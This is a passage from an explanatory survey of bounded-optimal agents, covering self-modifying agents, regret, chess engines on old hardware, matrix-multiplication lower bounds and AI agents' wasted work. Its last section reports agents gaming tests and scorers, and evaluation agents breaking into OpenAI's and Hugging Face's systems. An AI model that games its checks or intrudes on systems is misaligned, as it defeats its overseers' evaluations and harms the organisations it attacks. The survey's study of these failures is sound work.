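Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, also place the agent inside the environment, but keep its inputs and outputs. Their environment is a collection of cells that can simulate any Turing machine. Every cell follows the same rule, which depends on a limited number of nearby cells. The Game of Life is an example.

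The agent is an automaton that occupies a finite region of cells. It has an internal state θ, reads an input x from certain cells and writes an output y to others:

y = π(x; θ)

new θ = u(x; θ)

One step of the automaton may take k steps of the environment. After k steps, the contents of a region depend on what was in it and in the cells around it at the start. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if those surrounding cells are exactly the automaton's input cells, the automaton is equivalent to an ordinary agent in an environment that it can only partly observe.

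This restores a version of the original definition, with the region as the machine and its starting contents as the program. For any fixed score, some starting contents are therefore best. A glider that flies in and wrecks the region is formally an input that changes θ. But if the agent spreads beyond its region, someone has to redraw the boundary, and "this machine" then refers to something else.

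A finite automaton can't produce every possible pattern of behaviour, however large it is. Lewandowski and colleagues ask when such an agent should keep adapting. They define its *interactivity* over the next T steps as

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. An agent that always outputs 0 has low interactivity, because a very short program can describe its future. An agent that outputs coin tosses also has low interactivity, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. High interactivity requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the past.

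They prove that an agent's maximum interactivity is at most its capacity C, plus a constant, and at least some fixed fraction of C, minus a constant. A larger agent can therefore reach higher interactivity, but capacity still limits every finite agent.

Nobody can compute K in general, so the paper also defines a practical version of interactivity, in which the agent includes a predictor of its own future behaviour. One copy of the predictor stays frozen while another keeps learning, and interactivity is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. If the frozen copy's errors over three steps are 2, 3 and 4, and the learning copy's are 2, 1 and 1, the interactivity is 29 − 6 = 23.

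The main result is that an agent maximizing this quantity does worse if it stops learning. If its predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the difference is 0. If its way of choosing actions stops changing, the predictor can eventually learn to predict those actions, which leaves little for further learning to improve.

The result follows largely from the choice of objective, since interactivity directly rewards adaptation. It doesn't show that a mail sorter should keep learning. The version for automata also counts any change in internal state as "learning". An agent that endlessly repeats a stored random string of 1,000 bits has an interactivity of about 1,000 over the next 1,000 steps. It learns nothing in the usual sense, but it counts as learning because its internal state changes to keep track of its place in the string.

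A better reason to keep adapting is that a small agent can reuse its memory. Suppose an agent should copy a signal in some months and invert it in others, equally often. An agent with one bit of memory can record which response is currently right and change the bit after a mistake. An agent whose memory never changes is right half the time. The best program here is still a single fixed program, which includes a rule for updating the bit.

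Lewandowski and colleagues tested their objective on neural networks that observed only their own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. At each step, a network planned ten actions, compared the errors of the frozen and learning predictors on them, and adjusted its weights to increase the difference. Some were deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. Others were ReLU networks, which also replace negative numbers with zero between layers, so they can represent many more functions.

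The linear networks sustained their interactivity, and their actions resembled a slowly changing wave. The ReLU networks' interactivity collapsed, and their actions had no predictable structure. Deepening the linear networks raised their interactivity greatly, while widening them raised it only slightly.

These experiments reveal more about training than about the best achievable program. Adding layers lets a linear network change faster, but it can still represent only linear functions. The networks had at most four layers, but planning ten steps ahead meant training through the equivalent of up to 40 layers. Lewandowski and colleagues say the resulting instability may partly explain why the ReLU networks failed.

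### Self-modification by imperfect agents

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found that being able to rewrite itself does not harm a perfectly rational agent, provided the agent foresees the effects of a rewrite and judges them by its current utility function. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent is slightly imperfect.

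Their agent gets a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and values each step at γ times the one before, where γ is less than 1. From any point onward, it can expect at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. Suppose its choices at the start can be up to ε worse than the best possible. A loss of δ from step t onward counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start, so the agent may accept a successor that loses as much as ε/γᵗ⁻¹ from step t onward.

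With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss grows to 0.1 after 22 steps, 1 after 44, and 10 after 66, which is all the reward still available. An agent can lose this much if it earns 1 at each of the first 66 steps and then switches to a program that earns 0 forever, even though its loss measured from the start is less than 0.01.

A slightly wrong utility function or slightly wrong beliefs don't have this effect, because an agent that chooses perfectly has no reason to adopt a successor that would do worse by the agent's own standards. The table gives the largest possible losses, but their sizes aren't directly comparable because the meaning of ε differs from row to row.

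| Imperfection | Largest loss from step t onward | With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices up to ε short of the best at the start | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 10 from step 67 |
| Utility function wrong by up to ε per step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Predictions wrong by up to ε per step | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |

An agent that discounts the future too heavily can also lose utility, but that loss doesn't grow over time either. An agent with several of these faults can deteriorate exponentially whenever its choices are imperfect.

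These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. They assume the agent can switch to any available program at any step, that rewriting has no direct effect on its utility or its surroundings, and that no human operator corrects it. They also keep the agent separate from its environment because, without a boundary between the two, it is unclear what would count as self-modification. An agent that discounts less deteriorates more slowly. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the loss takes 917 steps to reach its maximum.

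The comparison also assumes that the original program would have stayed within ε of the best in every later situation. A guarantee that holds only at the start doesn't ensure this, because a program that never rewrites itself could also use a step counter to earn 1 for 66 steps and 0 afterwards. The loss can grow because discounting gives late failures little weight at the start, and self-modification is one way they can occur.

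The machine still has a well-defined best program, but "best" is measured by the discounted score. If the designer cares equally about every step and uses discounting only to make the calculation easier, a program with a nearly perfect discounted score can be very bad. Over 1,000 steps without discounting, the program that fails after step 66 scores 66 out of 1,000.

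## Judging agent designs against the best achievable program

An agent can fall short of the ideal because of its machine, its program or both. When the memoryless machine in the previous-signal task always outputs 0, the program accounts for 0.3 of the shortfall and the machine for 0.2. A designer who knows only the total shortfall can't tell whether to rewrite the program or buy a larger machine.

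### Regret against an unlimited agent

Many guarantees in machine learning concern only the total. Researchers call the difference between an agent's performance and that of the best possible agent its regret, and the best possible agent usually has unlimited time and memory. *General agents contain world models* uses a version of this standard. It considers agents that satisfy

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest probability that any policy achieves it)

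where δ is the agent's failure rate. "Any policy" includes policies that the agent's machine could never run.

Suppose two machines copy the current signal when they should output the previous one. One has no memory, and the other has one bit that its program never uses. Each has a failure rate of 0.2. The memoryless machine is already running its best program, but a different program would reduce the other's failure rate to 0.

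Regret is still the right measure for the theorem in *General agents contain world models*, which is about what a competent agent's choices reveal. If the agent meets the standard for all goals of up to n stages, one can work out each transition probability P of its environment from its choices, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The theorem also limits what a small machine can do. Suppose an environment has 500 states and two actions, and each action leads to one of two next states, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Either next state can be the more likely one for each of the 1,000 combinations of state and action, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such environments.

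If an agent succeeds at least half as often as the ideal agent on every goal of up to 23 stages, the error is below 0.2, which is small enough to tell 0.3 from 0.7. The agent's policy therefore reveals which environment it is for, so every environment needs a different policy. A machine with 990 bits of program memory can run at most 2⁹⁹⁰ programs, so it has a good enough program for at most one in 1,024 of these environments.

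### Bracketing the best achievable score

Designers rarely know the best achievable score, but they can often find limits on it. The score of any program already run on the machine is a lower limit. The ideal score is an upper limit, and a proof about all the programs the machine can run may give a tighter one.

Suppose an agent scores 0.62 and the ideal agent scores 1. Another program scores 0.70 on the same machine, and a proof shows that no program for this machine can score more than 0.75. The best program for the machine therefore scores between 0.70 and 0.75, so the agent's program accounts for 0.08 to 0.13 of its shortfall, and the machine accounts for the remaining 0.25 to 0.30.

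The lower limit is much easier to establish than the upper limit, because it takes just one good program, whereas an upper limit must also hold for programs that nobody has written.

### Modern chess programs on old computers

Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat Kasparov in 1997, had 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimates how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software, in this case Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. The experimenter simulated slower computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish could examine in a game, and calibrated its strength in 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of itself and older programs.

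Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor from 1994, could carry out about 70 million per second. So a desktop computer could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did, if anyone had known what program to run on it. Any 1994 program that played below that level on a 486 was short of the best achievable one.

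The experimenter estimates that the computing speeds are off by perhaps 20% and certainly by less than 50%. Memory is a bigger concern, because the simulation kept it constant, and a program that doesn't fit in a machine's memory isn't in that machine's feasible set. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* notes that Stockfish normally runs with 128 megabytes, which a computer of the 486 era could have had, though few did.

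One can also express the shortfall in points. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts Stockfish 8 at about 3,000 on a 300 MHz Pentium II, a common computer in 1997. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated d points above an opponent scores an average of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game. A lead of 150 points gives 0.70. The best program for that Pentium II therefore scores between 0.70 and 1.00 against a player of Kasparov's strength. A 1997 program that merely matched Kasparov on this computer, scoring 0.50, lost at least 0.20 points per game because of its design.

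Faster hardware doesn't make an old program competitive either. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes a match on a modern computer in which Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish. The result is too one-sided to measure the gap, but by the same formula it suggests a difference of at least 1,000 rating points.

Stockfish 8 is not the best program for a 486 either. Stockfish 11 was about 150 points stronger at modern speeds, and a program that is better on a fast computer can be worse on a slow one. In the forum discussion *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?*, lkaufman (2020) reported that a rival program, Komodo, was stronger than Stockfish when both looked less than about ten moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. In quick tests described there, the two programs were equally strong at about 15 milliseconds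 per move on a fairly fast machine. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a slow processor.

A common measure of algorithmic progress is how much less computation a newer program needs for the same performance. For chess, *Measuring hardware overhang* puts this factor at 100 to 1,000, or about ten years of hardware improvement. The gap narrows on very slow machines, where no program can do much. In noughts and crosses, the same gap would not affect the score if the old program already played perfectly within the time limit. A factor of 1,000 in computation can therefore correspond to a large shortfall in utility or to none.

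*Measuring hardware overhang* also suggests that future algorithms will make 100 to 1,000 times better use of today's hardware on other AI problems. This is speculative because the paper's only evidence comes from chess. The experimenter wanted to see the same test done on problems such as image and speech recognition.

### Proofs that little is left to gain

Finding a better program raises the lower bound on the best achievable score, but it doesn't show how much higher the score could go. That requires a proof that every program must do at least a certain amount of work. Such proofs are rare, and most concern how the work grows with the size of the problem.

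A recent example is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. For two grids with n rows and n columns, the school method takes n³ multiplications and Strassen's takes about n^2.81. By 2026 other researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent can get arbitrarily close to 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it published a proof that no method can do better. It also wrote a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains that the Lean version covers only methods that never divide, while the full proof also allows division.

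Kasanmascheff outlines the proof of the lower bound in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. The proof starts with a network that sorts a list and compares neighbouring items to find repeats. A matrix multiplication method with an exponent below 9/4 would allow many such networks to be compressed into one, further than the difficulty of finding repeats allows.

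This lower bound also applies to matrices of any given size. According to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions and subtractions. The table compares this minimum with some existing methods.

| Size | Minimum from the formula | Multiplications in an existing method |
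|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 6 | 23 (Laderman) |
| 4 × 4 | 12 | 48 (AlphaEvolve, for complex numbers) |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 2,965,821 | 282,475,249 (Strassen) |

For the largest size, the formula does not rule out a method that uses 95 times fewer multiplications than Strassen's. For matrices up to 16 × 16, the formula's lower bound is no higher than n², the number of entries in the result, which was already a known lower bound.

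The methods that approach the exponent of 9/4 don't narrow the gap at these sizes. OpenAI's October proof shows that such methods exist but doesn't construct one, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that the proof gives "no competitive finite matrix size". *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) constructs an explicit algorithm, but an algorithm with a good exponent can still have an enormous constant factor. Quanta Magazine (2022) explained that the record-holding methods of 2022 beat Strassen's only for absurdly large matrices. A machine with fixed memory may never hold a matrix large enough for the new methods to be worth using.

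Exact results exist for some small matrix sizes. Perminov (2026) explains in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* that 23 multiplications are the minimum for 3 × 3 matrices if the method uses only whole-number coefficients. The proof is for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Replacing each coefficient of a whole-number method by its remainder after division by 2 gives a method that works in this arithmetic, so the original method must also use at least 23 multiplications. This argument doesn't cover methods with coefficients such as 1/2, so the minimum could be 21 or 22 if those are allowed. Whether a program with 23 multiplications is the best possible therefore depends on which programs the machine can run.

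Even a program with the fewest possible multiplications may not be the fastest. The first method with 23 multiplications, which Julian Laderman published in 1976, used 98 additions. Later researchers reduced this to 62 and found other methods with 23 multiplications that use only 55. Perminov has collected 62,029 non-equivalent methods with 23 multiplications, partly because the choice of method affects the number of additions. On a real machine, moving numbers in and out of memory also takes time.

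The lower bounds also assume that the program must return the exact product of any two matrices. If an agent's matrices are all zero off the diagonal, n multiplications are enough. Another agent might do well with an approximate product, or might not need to multiply matrices at all. A lower bound for one step in a program limits the agent's score only if every good program has to perform that step.

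### Performance across work budgets

Bounded optimality gives a program a single score on a fixed machine, but a designer who can buy more computation needs to know how the score changes with the budget. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes describing this with a system's *grasp* of a task, which is the set of performance levels the system can reach at each work budget, given a fixed limit on outside help. Grasp is similar to a performance profile, with the added limit on outside help.

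The limit matters because a hint can replace computation, as when Halpern and Pass's agent with the locked safe received half of the combination. Two systems are therefore comparable only if they receive the same amount of help.

One system *dominates* another if it can reach every level of performance the other can, with no more work. A dominant system is therefore at least as good on any budget. Neither Komodo nor Stockfish dominated the other in the forum tests, so a designer had to know the time limit before choosing between them.

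Sunehag also considers how much work a system needs to succeed reliably. Suppose one language model solves a problem in 1/10 of its attempts and another in 2/5. The attempts are independent, and a program around the model checks each answer and stops at the first correct one. If each attempt succeeds with probability θ, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ

The weaker model needs a budget of 22 attempts to reach 90% reliability, and the stronger one needs five. These budgets give 90.2% and 92.2% reliability, while one attempt fewer would give 89.1% and 87.0%.

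The stronger model dominates if an attempt takes the same amount of work for both. Suppose instead that an attempt takes one unit of work for the weaker model and four for the stronger. For 50% reliability, the weaker model needs seven attempts, or 7 units, while the stronger needs two attempts, or 8 units. For 90%, they need 22 and 20 units. Neither model dominates in this case, and the better choice depends on how reliable the answer has to be.

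These numbers depend heavily on the attempts being independent. A success rate of 1/10 might instead mean that the model always solves one problem in ten and never solves the others. More attempts would then not raise the share of problems it solves above 10%.

Before measuring work, one has to decide what belongs to the system. Sunehag calls this the *system boundary*. A language-model agent usually consists of a trained model and a controller, a program that writes prompts, runs tests and decides when to try again. The controller's computation counts as work if the boundary includes both, but its prompts count as outside help if the boundary includes only the model.

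How much of an agent's shortfall is due to its program depends on where the boundary between machine and program is drawn. Suppose an agent solves 60% of its tasks. The best controller for its present model would solve 70%, and the best combination of model and controller for the same chips would solve 90%. A company that can change only the controller should treat the model as part of the machine, so the program accounts for 10 percentage points of the shortfall and the machine for 30. For a company that can also retrain the model, the program accounts for 30 points and the machine for 10.

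### The work of finding a better program

A small change to a program can save a lot of computation on the same machine. Sunehag's example is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell becomes 1 if it differs from its right-hand neighbour and 0 if it doesn't. The task is to find the value of one cell after T steps, where T is a power of 2. Simulating every step takes T(T + 1)/2 updates, which is 524,800 for T = 1,024.

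A short program can compute the value with work that grows in proportion to T rather than T². After two steps, the value depends only on the original cell and the one two places to its right, because the cell between them enters the calculation twice and cancels out. Repeating the argument shows that after 1,024 steps the value depends only on the original cell and the one 1,024 places to its right, so the program can scan along the row and compare the two.

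Finding such a program is a separate task. Sunehag uses the term *acquisition depth* for the least work needed to produce a system with a required capability from a given starting point, with little outside information. This measures the difficulty of design-time search. For example, building a table of chess endgames may take a huge amount of computation, but looking up a position in it takes very little.

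If finding the shortcut takes 50 million steps and each use saves 500,000, it takes 100 uses to save as many steps as the search took. The amount of work also depends on the starting point, since adapting an already trained language model can take far less work than training a new one.

This standard helps separate criticism of a program from criticism of its designer. The chess programs of 1994 fell well short of the best program a 486 could run, but finding a program like Stockfish took decades of further work. The programmers may still have done the best they could with the time and knowledge they had.

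### How much do AI agents overspend?

A single success gives only an upper limit on the work a task requires. In September 2026 about 10,000 OpenAI agents proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can develop a singularity in finite time when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. Sunehag reports that they used about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) over 88 hours. That total doesn't show whether a better-organized group could have found the proof with a tenth of the tokens.

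Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, compare spending with an exact minimum. In their motivating example, an agent has to change one icon on a web page. This takes a two-line edit, but the agent may reread the whole project first. They built a simulator with 121 editing tasks and defined the cost of an attempt as

seconds + 0.02 × tokens + 0.5 × tool calls + 1.5 × files read in full

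The baseline for each task is a sequence of actions constructed to succeed with the fewest possible resources. An agent's redundancy is the extra resources it uses divided by the baseline's total, so a redundancy of 1 means that it used twice as many as necessary.

Yin and Feng compared four policies. One reads every file before editing. Another follows a fixed routine of searching, editing and testing. A third, adaptive retrieval, reads the files that a search finds and follows links between them. Their proposed policy, E3, estimates how large the task is, tries the smallest plan that might work, and widens the search if a test fails.

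| Policy | Tasks solved | Average cost | Average redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything first | 100% | 122.9 | 12.9 |
| Fixed routine | 66.9% | 17.2 | 1.29, on solved tasks only |
| Adaptive retrieval | 100% | 22.1 | 1.21 |
| E3 | 100% | 18.6 | 0.55 |
| Cheapest successful sequence | 100% | 11.7 | 0 |

Reading everything was most wasteful on the simplest tasks, with a redundancy of 22.1, compared with 5.4 on the hardest. Yin and Feng point out that this is partly because reading a whole project takes about the same amount of work for every task, while the minimum is lower for easy ones. On the hardest tasks, E3 was more wasteful than adaptive retrieval, with a redundancy of 0.73 compared with 0.42, because it sometimes started with a plan that was too small.

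E3 estimates the size of a task partly from the wording of the request, so it could have benefited from rules that matched the benchmark's phrases. Yin and Feng therefore reworded every request to avoid the words that E3 looks for. The share of tasks it estimated correctly fell from 85% to 67%, but it still solved every task, and its average cost rose by 9%.

The minimum in this study is probably too low to be a fair standard for any policy, because it assumes knowledge of which edits the task needs, but an agent has to find this out. Suppose half of all tasks need a quick check that takes 4 units of work, the other half need a full search that takes 10, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. An agent that tries the quick check first, and does the full search if that fails, averages 9 units. Always doing the full search takes 10. The minimum averages 7, so even the better policy uses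 2 units more. A better program wouldn't remove that difference, because it comes from missing information. The real waste in E3 is therefore likely to be smaller than a redundancy of 0.55 suggests.

These results come mainly from simulated policies, all of which could make an edit once they had seen the relevant text. Yin and Feng also ran a smaller test on a real software library with GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. Unnecessary reading was less of a problem there but still occurred, and E3 again used the fewest resources, with about the same success rate as the other policies. This is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, which use much stronger models.

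How a test limits resources can also change which agent looks best. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes fixed limits, such as a memory cap, from budgets that an agent can divide according to the value of its goals. Suppose one task takes 2 minutes and another takes 8. An agent with 10 minutes for both can solve both, but an agent limited to 5 minutes per task can solve only the first. A benchmark that caps time per task can therefore underrate an agent that would divide its time well.

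Foster also suggests judging an agent's decisions relative to the time, information and resources it had when it made them. This is fairer than comparing them with the ideal decision, but it can miss waste spread over many decisions. Rereading one file to be safe may be reasonable, but a program that does this before every small edit could score much worse than one that doesn't.

### Best on the test, bad at the goal

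A bounded-optimal program is best only according to the utility function the designer uses to score it. If that function only partly captures the designer's goal, the highest-scoring program may achieve the goal poorly.

Suppose programmers want a function that gives the right answer for every input, but they check only ten inputs. An agent can pass by writing a table of those ten answers, which gives wrong answers for every other input. If writing the table takes 100 units of work and writing a correct function takes 500, the way to pass that takes the least work fails the goal. Sunehag shows that this happens whenever it takes less work to pass the test without meeting the goal than to do both.

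Searching harder for a good program can then make the outcome worse. Suppose one program does the intended task and scores 0.8 on both the test and the goal, while another exploits the test and scores 1.0 on the test but 0.1 on the goal. A weak search might find only the first program, but a thorough search would find both and choose the second.

Sunehag also describes a method for finding routines that save work on a fixed set of training tasks. The method tries every routine up to a certain length, running each in alternation with an exhaustive search that is sure to find an answer eventually. It keeps the routine with the least total work, including the work of checking its answers. The chosen routine can't do worse on the training tasks than the exhaustive search alone, but it may save nothing on other tasks.

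An impossible task is an extreme case, because an agent can pass the test only by cheating. In August 2026 OpenAI and investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported that agents in security evaluations had broken into OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Sunehag, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat the scorer had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. It is unclear from the reports how much of this behavior was due to limited reasoning and how much to competing objectives.

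A test is *sound* if every program that passes it meets the goal, and *complete* if every program that meets the goal passes it. A machine can therefore achieve the goal if one of its programs passes a sound test, and can't if none of its possible programs can pass a complete test. The ten-input check is complete but not sound, so one pass doesn't show that a machine can run a correct function, but a proof that no program for the machine can pass would show that it can't.
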